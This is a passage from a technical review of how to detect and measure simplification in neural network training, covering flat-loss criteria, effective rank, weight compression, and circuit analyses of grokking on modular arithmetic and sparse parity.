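A workable rule is to call the loss flat if it changes by less than it varies between seeds and by less than 5% of the preceding drop. The 5% cut-off is a convention, and others are defensible if stated in advance.

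Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured seed variation in this way for a language model with 124 million parameters, throughout training after the warm-up. They first smoothed each curve with a moving average over roughly the last 100 steps. The variation was 0.011 when only the initial weights differed and 0.016 when only the data order differed. They point out that no single threshold for a meaningful difference in loss suits every set-up.

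Seed variation depends on the training settings. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation over five seeds at 111 million parameters, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and didn't fully recover. Such spikes inflate the seed variation, so almost any change would pass the first test. Comparing the change with the preceding drop guards against this.

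The loss can pass both tests and still be changing. If every seed's loss falls by 0.008 in the window, the fall is probably real, even though it is smaller than a variation of 0.011 between seeds. The change is therefore worth reporting for each seed.

The second test gives different results for the two networks that Hoogland and colleagues trained. In the regression transformer, the test loss fell by 0.05 during the late simplification. That is 2.3% of the drop while the network was learning the task, which passes the test, but 71% of the 0.07 drop in the stage just before, which does not. The result depends on which earlier window is used for comparison, so the window always needs to be stated. In the language model, the local learning coefficient fell by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but the test loss also fell by 0.18, which is 15% of the drop in the stage before. This was therefore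 not simplification at nearly constant loss.

The learning rate also needs monitoring, because lowering it can reduce the loss by itself. Liu and colleagues found that the loss curve depends mainly on the ratio of the learning rate to the weight norm. Removing weight decay changed the curve substantially, but adjusting the learning rate to restore the ratio brought it back to within 0.005 of the original on average. Runs with and without weight decay may therefore need different learning rates for their losses to match.

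### Linear and logarithmic axes

The same curve can look flat or steep depending on its axes. This table gives the fall in test loss for the regression transformer, first per 10,000 steps, which is the slope on a linear time axis, and then per doubling of the step number, which is the slope on a logarithmic one:

| Steps | Fall in test loss | Per 10,000 steps | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–40,000 | 2.21 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
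| 40,000–126,000 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 126,000–320,000 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| 320,000–500,000 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

The curve keeps getting flatter on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it falls slightly faster in the last stage than in the two before. Part of that late fall may come from the learning rate decay that began at step 250,000.

Hoogland and colleagues used logarithmic time to find the boundaries between stages, because both the loss and the local learning coefficient change more slowly as training goes on. They note that the boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for treating a slope as zero. Even with these choices fixed, the procedure split the language model's last stage in two for three of the five seeds.

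The choice between a linear and a logarithmic vertical axis matters most when the loss is close to zero. As the margin of the two-weight classifier grew from 7 to 14, the loss fell roughly a thousandfold, which would be visible on a logarithmic axis but not on a linear one. For losses this small, it helps to report the ratio as well as the difference.

### What a flat average can hide

Suppose that 80% of the test examples are ordinary and 20% are unusual, and that both groups start with a loss of 0.50. During the window, the loss on ordinary examples falls to 0.45 and the loss on unusual ones rises to 0.70. The average loss is still 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.50, even though the network has become better at ordinary examples and much worse at unusual ones.

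Averages over real text also hide a lot of movement. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. The average fell smoothly because different tokens dropped at different times. The researchers also let their fitted curves rise, to allow for tokens that the model forgets.

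If examples are sorted into groups after the fact, noise alone will produce some groups that improve and some that worsen. Researchers can avoid this by defining the groups in advance, for example by length or word frequency, or by finding them with one seed and testing them on another. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same tokens tended to drop at similar times in different runs, so real groups should often reappear with a second seed.

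Measurements on rare words may need more seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in the larger models, but not in the smaller ones. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words.

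### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Changes can also cancel within a single example, when movement of the weights in one direction lowers its loss and movement in another raises it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate these effects. It has three steps:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the training loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found. Discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.
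2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss in that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over time gives the example's projected loss.
3. For each direction, group the examples whose projected losses change in similar ways at similar times.

The earlier case might split like this:

| Group | Share | Change from direction 1 | Change from direction 2 | Total |
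|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Unusual | 20% | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average | | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |

Kangaslahti and colleagues define a hidden breakthrough as one that comes after the average loss has gone flat. They date each example's breakthrough to the point where its loss curve bends upward most sharply. On a falling loss, that formula picks the end of the drop rather than the start, so anyone reusing it should check the sign. The formula also sets no minimum size, so it will mark a breakthrough even on a curve that is flat apart from noise.

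The first test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss levelled off at around step 1,000 of 10,000. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position (units, tens and so on), but it didn't isolate the digits that need a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, the best group was 97% carries, and 36% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none for the ordinary loss curves.

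As a control, random directions still gave a group that was 90% carries, so finding carries doesn't depend much on choosing special directions. But only 3% of the groups from random directions had a hidden breakthrough, so noise is unlikely to explain the 36%. The 97% overstates the evidence for carries, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings based on performance on this task and the figure comes from the best of many groups.

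They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. Along one direction, the projected losses of two groups moved in opposite ways. One group was noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other was similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The falls in one group's projected loss were generally larger than the rises in the other's. Opposite movement was common across directions. Along an average direction, the projected loss rose over the run for 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens, and they removed those tokens before grouping.

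POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and these experiments used only small models. They were also the runs with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, which were too short for weight decay to have much effect, so they show learning hidden by the average loss rather than slow simplification. If a complexity measure falls in a window like this, the network may also be learning something new. Logging the loss for a few groups chosen in advance takes much less compute than POLCA and would detect the larger cases of hidden learning.

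## Measuring the weights: norm, rank and description length

Once a window of training passes the test for a flat loss, the weights are the easiest place to look for change. Most weight measures can be computed from a saved checkpoint, without running the network on any data. These measures track different properties and can move in opposite directions over the same window.

### Norm, rank and sparsity

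The squared norm of a weight matrix is the sum of its squared entries. It shows how large the weights are but not how they are arranged, and for that researchers look at singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one direction of the input, stretches it by some factor and sends it to one direction of the output. The stretch factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and their squares add up to the squared norm. Here are four measures for two matrices that each have four nonzero singular values:

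| Measure | Formula | (4, 4, 4, 4) | (13, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | Σσᵢ² | 64 | 172 |
| Exact rank | number of nonzero σᵢ | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 4 | 2.0 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 4 | 1.02 |

Exact rank is of little use for trained weights, because noise keeps almost every singular value slightly above zero. Effective rank instead divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. In the second matrix the shares are 13/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16. Their entropy is 0.69, so the effective rank is exp(0.69), or about 2.0.

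In this example the norm rises while the rank falls, but either can change without the other. Doubling every singular value quadruples the squared norm but doesn't change the effective or stable rank. Changing the singular values from (4, 4, 4, 4) to (8, 0, 0, 0) keeps the squared norm at 64 but reduces every kind of rank to 1.

Stable rank takes less compute than effective rank, but it barely counts small singular values when one is much larger. With one singular value of 20 and a hundred of 1, stable rank is 1.25 and effective rank is about 73. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank for this reason, and reports that it predicts how far one can compress a matrix in practice. But if the hundred small directions are leftover noise, an effective rank of 73 greatly overstates how many directions the network uses.

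Sparsity measures how many weights are close to zero. For n weights, Hoyer sparsity is (√n − r)/(√n − 1), where r is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their norm. It is 0 when all weights have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. A cruder measure is the share of weights with magnitude below a cut-off such as 0.001, but that share can rise simply because weight decay shrinks all the weights. A matrix can also be sparse without having low rank, or the reverse. The 4 × 4 identity matrix is three-quarters zeros and has rank 4, while a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has no zeros and has rank 1.

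| Measure | Cost for an m × n matrix | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | One pass over the weights | How the weights are arranged |
| Effective rank | All singular values, about mn × min(m, n) operations | Overall size, and whether small directions are noise |
| Stable rank | The norm and the largest singular value | Many active directions beside one large one |
| Sparsity | One pass over the weights | Structure spread over many weights |

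The norm is quick to compute, so it can be logged every few steps. Doubling both dimensions of a matrix multiplies the compute needed to find all its singular values by about eight, so for large models it makes sense to compute effective rank only at saved checkpoints.

All four measures describe the weights rather than the function they compute, so the rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier can change them while the output stays the same. If two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 cuts the effective rank of the incoming matrix from 2 to about 1.36 and raises its squared norm from 2 to 101. A change in one matrix is therefore weak evidence of simplification unless the neighbouring matrices change in a similar way.

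A single figure for a whole network also depends on which matrices are averaged and how they are weighted, so another average could give a different trend. *Spectral Weight Decay* weights each matrix by its smaller dimension and leaves out the token embeddings and the output layer.

### How weight decay lowers rank

Weight decay alone can't change effective rank. Each step multiplies the whole matrix by the same factor, so every singular value shrinks in proportion. Effective rank falls only if the gradient offsets the decay in some directions while the others keep shrinking.

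Effective rank can fall without any new simplification. A random matrix spreads its weight over nearly all directions. For example, the 128 × 194 first-layer matrix in Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer started with an effective rank of 114.6, out of a possible 128. Training starts from such a matrix, and weight decay slowly erases it. In their one-layer transformer, decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the initial weights had shrunk to 2% of their size. That alone reduced the effective rank of the matrix feeding the hidden layer to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network grokked. They therefore measured falls in effective rank only from step 4,000 onward. For other runs with AdamW, the equivalent wait is about four times the 1/(ηλ) steps used earlier to set the length of a run.

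### Rank across tasks

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked singular values in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. They varied the amount of training data and the weight decay:

| Share of data used for training | Weight decay | Generalization | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None within the run | Stays high |
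| 30% | 1.0 | Late and sudden (grokking) | Falls around the drop in test loss |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Ends lower |
| 90% | None | Early | Low from early in training |

The networks that generalized ended with lower rank, including those trained without weight decay, so the low rank isn't just a side effect of it. Yunis and colleagues say the rank fell as the test loss dropped, but Mehendale and Chopra dated the fall more finely and place most of it after the onset of grokking.

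Their effective rank figures aren't comparable with those in most other papers, because they use the entropy itself, divided by the exact rank, rather than the exponential of the entropy. A small fall in their plots can therefore correspond to a large fall in the usual effective rank. For example, if a matrix goes from 128 equal singular values to 64, its usual effective rank halves, but the entropy falls by only 14%, from 4.85 to 4.16.

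They then studied four larger set-ups: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator (UNet), a speech recognizer (LSTM) and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Effective rank generally fell during training in nearly all the weight matrices. This shows that learning tends to concentrate weight matrices in fewer directions, but the loss was also falling for much of that time, so it isn't evidence of simplification at nearly constant loss.

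Three further tests help with the interpretation:

- **Removing directions.** Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer left performance close to that of the full network. Deleting the larger half did much more damage. The large directions therefore carry most of the function.
- **Changing weight decay.** Stronger weight decay gave lower rank in all four set-ups, until it was so strong that the weights collapsed toward zero.
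- **Random labels.** A network trained on images with shuffled labels fitted them perfectly, as did one trained on the true labels. The inner layers had much higher rank with shuffled labels.

The random-label test is the most informative, because both networks reached zero training error. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated it with VGG and the LSTM and got similar results, though the difference was less pronounced in VGG, and the LSTM didn't fit the random labels completely. The thesis also reports the fall in rank during grokking for a 12-layer network trained on handwritten digits, a task whose simple solution isn't known in advance.

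Yunis and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the effect of weight decay. The large directions do most to reduce the loss, so removing the small ones shrinks the weights with the least increase in loss. Theory supports this in some settings. *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* cites a proof that if a ReLU network is deep enough, the smallest-norm weights that fit its data have low stable rank. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* reports that the bias toward low rank requires weight decay and gets stronger with more weight decay, smaller batches and higher learning rates.

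Yunis notes that performance collapses when the rank gets too low, and that the lowest workable rank probably differs between tasks. Sorting images into ten classes may need few directions, while a language model may need more to memorize many rare words.

Language models seem able to reach nearly the same loss with weights of much lower rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* reports that when a model with 257 million parameters was trained with a penalty on its singular values, its mean effective rank ended 2.17 times lower than without the penalty, while its validation loss was only 1.10% higher. This suggests that loss only loosely constrains the rank of a language model's weights, but because the comparison is between two separate runs, it doesn't show a model simplifying over time.

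### Compressing the weights

A network with small weights can still contain a lot of information. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single positive weight of maximum size M and precision δ, which can hold log₂(M/δ) bits. Weight decay limits M, but the network can still store detail in the later decimal places. With M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the weight holds about 6.6 bits. Halving M removes one bit, while refining δ to 0.0001 adds about 6.6.

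Description length is meant to measure this information directly. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. DeMoss and colleagues found that when they compressed the weights with bzip2, a standard file compressor, the compressed size stayed almost flat throughout training, because the weights contain so much random detail from initialization and training that it hides everything else.

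Their solution is to throw away detail that the loss doesn't depend on, much as JPEG throws away detail that the eye doesn't notice. For each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. For every weight matrix, keep the fewest top singular directions whose singular values add up to a share τ of the total. Use this shortened form only if it takes fewer numbers than the full matrix, which for a 128 × 512 matrix means at most 102 directions.
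2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Compute the training loss with the simplified weights. If it differs from the original loss by 1 or more, reject them.
4. Otherwise compress them with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, chosen by an automatic search, and keep the smallest file.

This gives files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression does. It takes much more computation than the other measures because the loss must be recalculated for each candidate.

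DeMoss and colleagues applied this complexity measure to small transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The complexity of regularized networks rose as they memorized their training data, then fell as they generalized. Unregularized networks never generalized, and their complexity rose and stayed high.

Regularization accounts for part of the fall. The main experiments used weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of effective rank. The noise limits fine detail in the weights and the penalty discourages high rank, so training directly favored weights that this procedure can compress. The unregularized networks lacked that pressure and also failed to generalize, so comparing them with the regularized networks can't separate the effect of regularization from that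 of generalization. A better negative control would keep the same regularization but use random labels or too little data to generalize.

The measured complexity also depends on the tolerance, which lets the loss rise by 1. A loss of 1 means giving the right answer a probability of about 37%, so a network with almost no training loss can become much less confident and still pass step 3. As margins grow, the weights can also be rounded more coarsely before the loss rises by 1. Margins probably don't explain the whole pattern, because unregularized networks can also keep widening their margins, yet their complexity stayed high. The rise and fall in complexity also appeared at other tolerances.

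When the method used rounding alone, its complexity estimates were about twice as high, and they did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. A description-length curve may therefore be flat only because the compressor is too crude.

The measured description lengths also don't yet guarantee good generalization. A theorem limits the gap between training and test error in terms of description length, but none of the networks compressed far enough for this limit to be useful. With about 2,550 training examples, as in the addition task, a useful limit would require a description of less than a kilobyte.

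Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate description length differently in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They replace each weight with one of four symbols according to its quartile within its layer, then cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks. They score each distinct block's complexity by how often small random programs produce it, and repeats of a block add very little to the total. Because the symbols depend only on the order of the weights, shrinking all the weights equally can't lower the score.

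In a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97, this score stayed high until about step 1,000, dropped sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. Smaller weights alone are therefore unlikely to explain the fall in description length during grokking. But the method includes no test of whether the detail it discards matters to the loss. The score also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the neurons, so comparing checkpoints from one run is safer than comparing different networks.

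### When the norm rises and the rank falls

Effective rank can fall because small directions shrink, which lowers the norm, or because large ones grow, which raises it. Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer is a clear example of the second.

As described earlier, AdamW's ε gave this network an effective learning rate of 100,000 late in training, and the norm of its first layer grew from 726 to 1,040 despite weight decay. Over the same 80,000 steps, the layer's effective rank fell from 115 to 105.

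Some gradient remained because the fit was still imperfect. On test inputs, the output for the correct class was typically only about 0.60 at step 20,000, against a target of 1, so larger weights would still reduce the loss. In the first layer, the 65 largest directions' share of the gradient's squared size rose from 43% to 87%. Over 15 runs, the combined size of those 65 directions grew from 659 to 1,002, while that of the other 63 grew only from 316 to 344, so the smaller directions became a smaller share of the total even though they didn't shrink.

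Mehendale and Chopra's restarts from step 20,000 covered more settings than those already mentioned. These are averages over three runs, each trained to step 100,000:

| Continued with | Effective learning rate | Final norm | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start, step 20,000) | | 726 | 115.1 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 658 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 775 | 114.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ (original) | 100,000 | 1,040 | 104.8 |
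| Gradient descent | 100,000 | 833 | 108.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 100,000 | 1,093 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 1,582 | 94.7 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸, no weight decay | 100,000 | 1,257 | 97.8 |

The effect also appeared with SGD with momentum, so it isn't specific to AdamW. It depends on the effective learning rate. Test accuracy was 100% in every run, so accuracy alone wouldn't show any difference between them.

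Weight decay had the opposite effect in this network from the one Yunis and colleagues found. In full runs without weight decay, effective rank fell by 14.9% from its peak after the network had grokked, but with a coefficient of 0.1 it fell by only 0.5%. Weight decay lowered the rank in their networks by removing small directions, whereas in this network the rank fell because large directions grew, and weight decay limited that growth. The fall without weight decay also qualifies the claim that networks need weight decay to move toward low rank, although an effective rank of 98 out of 128 is not low.

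The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Stable rank, calculated from the norms and largest singular values at the start and end of the original run, fell by nearly 40%, from about 43 to 26, while effective rank fell by 9%. But the matrix became harder to truncate, because the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy rose from 65 to 89. A fall in effective rank alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has become simpler. Plotting the norm beside it, or better, all the singular values, shows which of the two kinds of fall has happened.

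This network also grokked without an overall fall in norm. Its first layer started with 128 × 194 random weights of variance 1, which gives a norm of about 158. By step 20,000, after grokking began around step 12,600, the norm had more than quadrupled. A 2025 theorem by Boursier and colleagues describes networks whose norm falls after they have fitted their data, but this run was outside the limit the theorem assumes. A falling norm can therefore lead to late generalization but is not required for it.

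Networks that generalize don't always have a low norm, either. Yunis and colleagues trained one network on 90% of the data without weight decay and another that grokked with weight decay. Both generalized, but the first had a much higher norm. They suggest that the two networks have low rank in common, but caution that high-rank solutions might generalize too.

### Few directions of travel, but no compression

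Another measure of simplicity is the number of directions in which the weights move during training. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 303,000 weights to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time. Xu measured how far every weight had moved from its starting value at each checkpoint, found the main directions of movement across checkpoints, and rebuilt the final network using only the top few. Five to ten directions were enough for more than 90% accuracy on both tasks.

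Attempts to compress this network failed, even though it sounds very simple. For each weight matrix, Xu took the total change from the initial weights, kept only its largest singular directions and added the result back to the initial weights. Accuracy was about 1%, which is chance, with 64 of the 128 directions and above 99% with all of them. Keeping only the largest 50% of the changes to individual weights also gave chance accuracy, even though they made up 99.3% of the squared size of the total change.

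The two results are compatible because the dimension of the training path is a different quantity from the rank of the weight matrices. Each direction in weight space is a list of 303,000 numbers, one for each weight, and the matrices inside it can have full rank. If the weights moved in a straight line, the path would have one dimension whatever the final network looked like. Storing five such directions takes about 1.5 million numbers, five times as many as storing the network itself.

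A simple path isn't a sign of generalization either. In networks trained on three tasks, the main direction accounted for about 70–80% of the movement in runs without weight decay, which never generalized, but only about 50–55% in runs that grokked.

Xu concludes that the solution is incompressible, but the test leaves room for doubt because Xu truncated the change in the weights rather than the final weights. With a weight decay of 1.0, the initial random weights have almost disappeared by the end of training. The total change is therefore roughly the learned matrix minus the initial random matrix, which has nearly full rank. Once truncated, the change cancels only part of the random matrix, and the rest stays in the network as noise.

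This can't easily explain everything, because scaling the total change up or down by just 5% also reduced accuracy to chance, and such a small scaling should bring back only a little of the initial noise. But when Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final matrices of their one-layer transformer one at a time, the model kept its accuracy with about 13 directions or fewer in the truncated matrix. Truncating Xu's final weights in the same way would show whether the multi-task networks really differ.

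## Measuring the circuit: what the outputs depend on

Researchers can find out which parts of a network its outputs depend on by truncating a weight matrix, or removing neurons, attention heads or frequencies, and then checking the accuracy. If more parts can be removed without changing the outputs as training continues, the circuit that produces those outputs has become simpler, regardless of how the weights as a whole have changed.

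### The algorithm for addition modulo 113

The best understood case is the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. In 2023 they worked out the algorithm it had learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding matrix turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the wave repeats as a runs through all 113 values.
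2. The attention and hidden layers combine these waves using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. The output layer adds up these values over several frequencies.

One frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. This network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

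Removing parts of the network confirmed that it works this way. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only ten directions of the 512 hidden neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, the loss halved. Deleting those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

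### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the earlier checkpoints and look for it. They used three measures:

- **Restricted loss.** Write the outputs for all 113 × 113 inputs as a sum of waves in a and b, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Keep the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, set the rest to zero, and compute the loss. It falls as the general algorithm becomes able to solve the task by itself.
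- **Excluded loss.** Remove only the key-frequency waves and compute the training loss. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this barely affects a network that has only memorized. The excluded loss rises as the fit to the training data comes to depend on the general algorithm.
- **Gini coefficient.** Take the Fourier transform of a weight matrix and measure how unequal the sizes of its frequency components are. The coefficient is 0 if all components are the same size and close to 1 if a few contain everything. With 56 frequencies, of which five are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

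Restricted and excluded loss can only be computed in hindsight, because different runs settle on different key frequencies. Computing them also requires knowing the algorithm the network learns. Nanda and colleagues say their measures are specific to small networks on this task and don't predict when generalization will happen.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The measures divide the run into three phases:

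| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Already tiny | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Whether the network gets simpler during circuit formation depends on the measure. Its sum of squared weights falls, but its number of mechanisms rises because it is building a second one alongside the first.

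During cleanup, the network simplifies by removing its memorizing parts, while training loss stays nearly constant. The sum of squared weights drops sharply and the Gini coefficients rise sharply. The general algorithm already works by then, but the memorized part of the outputs still interferes with it on test inputs. Test loss drops as that interference disappears.

The phases can overlap. Mehendale and Chopra computed the restricted and excluded losses for 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, the restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the grokking onset, and the excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it. Test accuracy was already climbing by then, so the networks were still shifting to the general algorithm while they were losing the memorized solution.

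### Why weight decay favors the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for the replacement in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. Cross-entropy rewards large outputs for the right answer and weight decay penalizes large weights, so training should strengthen the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other.

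A simple example has two circuits in a two-layer ReLU network without biases. Doubling all the weights quadruples the network's outputs, so a circuit's squared norm is proportional to the size of its output. Suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 10 per unit of output and the memorizing circuit needs 30. Both circuits give the right answer on training inputs, but the memorizing circuit confidently gives a wrong answer on test inputs.

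| Output of general circuit | Output of memorizing circuit | Training margin | Squared norm | Test margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 300 | −10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 220 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 180 | +2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | +10 |

The training margin is the same in every row, so the training loss is too, while the squared norm falls steadily. The test answer changes from wrong to right only once, when the general circuit becomes the stronger of the two. A gradual change inside the network can therefore produce a sudden jump in test accuracy.

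A delay appears only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where each circuit was a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. With a slow but efficient general circuit, the simulation grokked. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the general circuit was the less efficient of the two, test loss stayed high.

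Their reason for expecting the general circuit to be more efficient is that it already handles new examples. A memorizing circuit has to store each one, so its cost rises with the size of the training set. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, with memorization the cheaper solution below it. They tested four predictions on one-layer transformers:

- **Cost of memorizing.** Networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce the same outputs as the dataset grew. Networks that used the trigonometric algorithm didn't.
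- **Ungrokking.** They trained networks on the full addition table until they were perfect, then continued on a small part of it. Below a sharp threshold in the size of that part, accuracy on the removed examples fell to nearly zero.
- **Strength of weight decay.** The account implies that the critical size doesn't depend on how strong weight decay is, and the threshold for ungrokking hardly moved when they varied it.
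- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist. Of 200 runs, at least six ended at middling test accuracy long after fitting the training data. One of them reached 83%. This result is weaker than the others because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

Ungrokking is the most surprising of these, because the second stage of training adds no new examples and no wrong answers. It also shows that pressure toward smaller weights can destroy generalization. If the training set is small enough, the memorizing solution is simpler, in the sense that it has smaller weights.

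### Evidence since then

Varma and colleagues' account relies on weight decay, and they acknowledge that it is incomplete because grokking can also occur without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the weight norm rose during grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and a 2024 experiment in which the norm behaved similarly on handwritten digits under a modified loss. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction with the Adam optimizer, where the networks generalized even though their weight norm increased throughout.

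These results add to the evidence that the norm doesn't have to fall, but they don't refute the idea of efficiency, which concerns the ratio of output to weight. The normalized margin measures efficiency for a whole network, and under cross-entropy it tends to rise late in training even as the norm grows. Varma and colleagues suggest that a similar effect adds to the effect of weight decay, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. That explanation doesn't account for Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer, which grokked under squared error without weight decay.

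Other results fit the account better. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same set-up and weight decay grokked at nearly the same norm. With a weight decay of 3, the norm was between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. The norm was about 55 with a weight decay of 1 and 63 with 0.3. Weaker decay also lets the weights settle at a larger norm, so the norm at grokking may partly reflect where they would have settled anyway.

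*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared ordinary backpropagation with other learning rules on modular addition. Networks trained with backpropagation grokked, while those trained with several rules that don't follow the gradient exactly, including one that uses only its sign, fitted the training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The experiment also measured how much weight remained in directions that don't affect the training outputs. This measure separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't, with no overlap across nine configurations with three seeds each. The networks that failed had kept weight that wasn't needed to fit the training data, as the cleanup account predicts.

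### Sparse and dense subnetworks

On some tasks, researchers can count the neurons in the final circuit without first knowing the algorithm. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) did this for sparse parity in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. The input is a string of forty values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, whose positions the network has to learn from the training data. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

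The active subnetwork at each checkpoint was found by ranking the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removing the smallest first. The subnetwork's size is the smallest number of neurons that still gives the same prediction as the full network on every input tested. This number fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

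These sizes make sense for the task. Three values have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can each detect one combination. Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six neurons. They therefore suspect that the networks use something similar, though they didn't trace the computation itself. A smaller solution with four neurons exists, but none of the runs found it.

Until shortly before grokking, the neurons that ended up in the sparse subnetwork had a similar average norm to the other neurons. Their average norm then grew quickly, while the other neurons' norms slowly decayed. The network's total norm would not show this split, because it combines the growth of a few neurons with the decay of hundreds. After grokking, the sparse subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons no longer did.

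The name "memorizing" for the earlier, dense network is only approximate. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking was above chance and matched the share of test pairs, such as 5 + 3, whose reverse, 3 + 5, was in the training set. The network had apparently already learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

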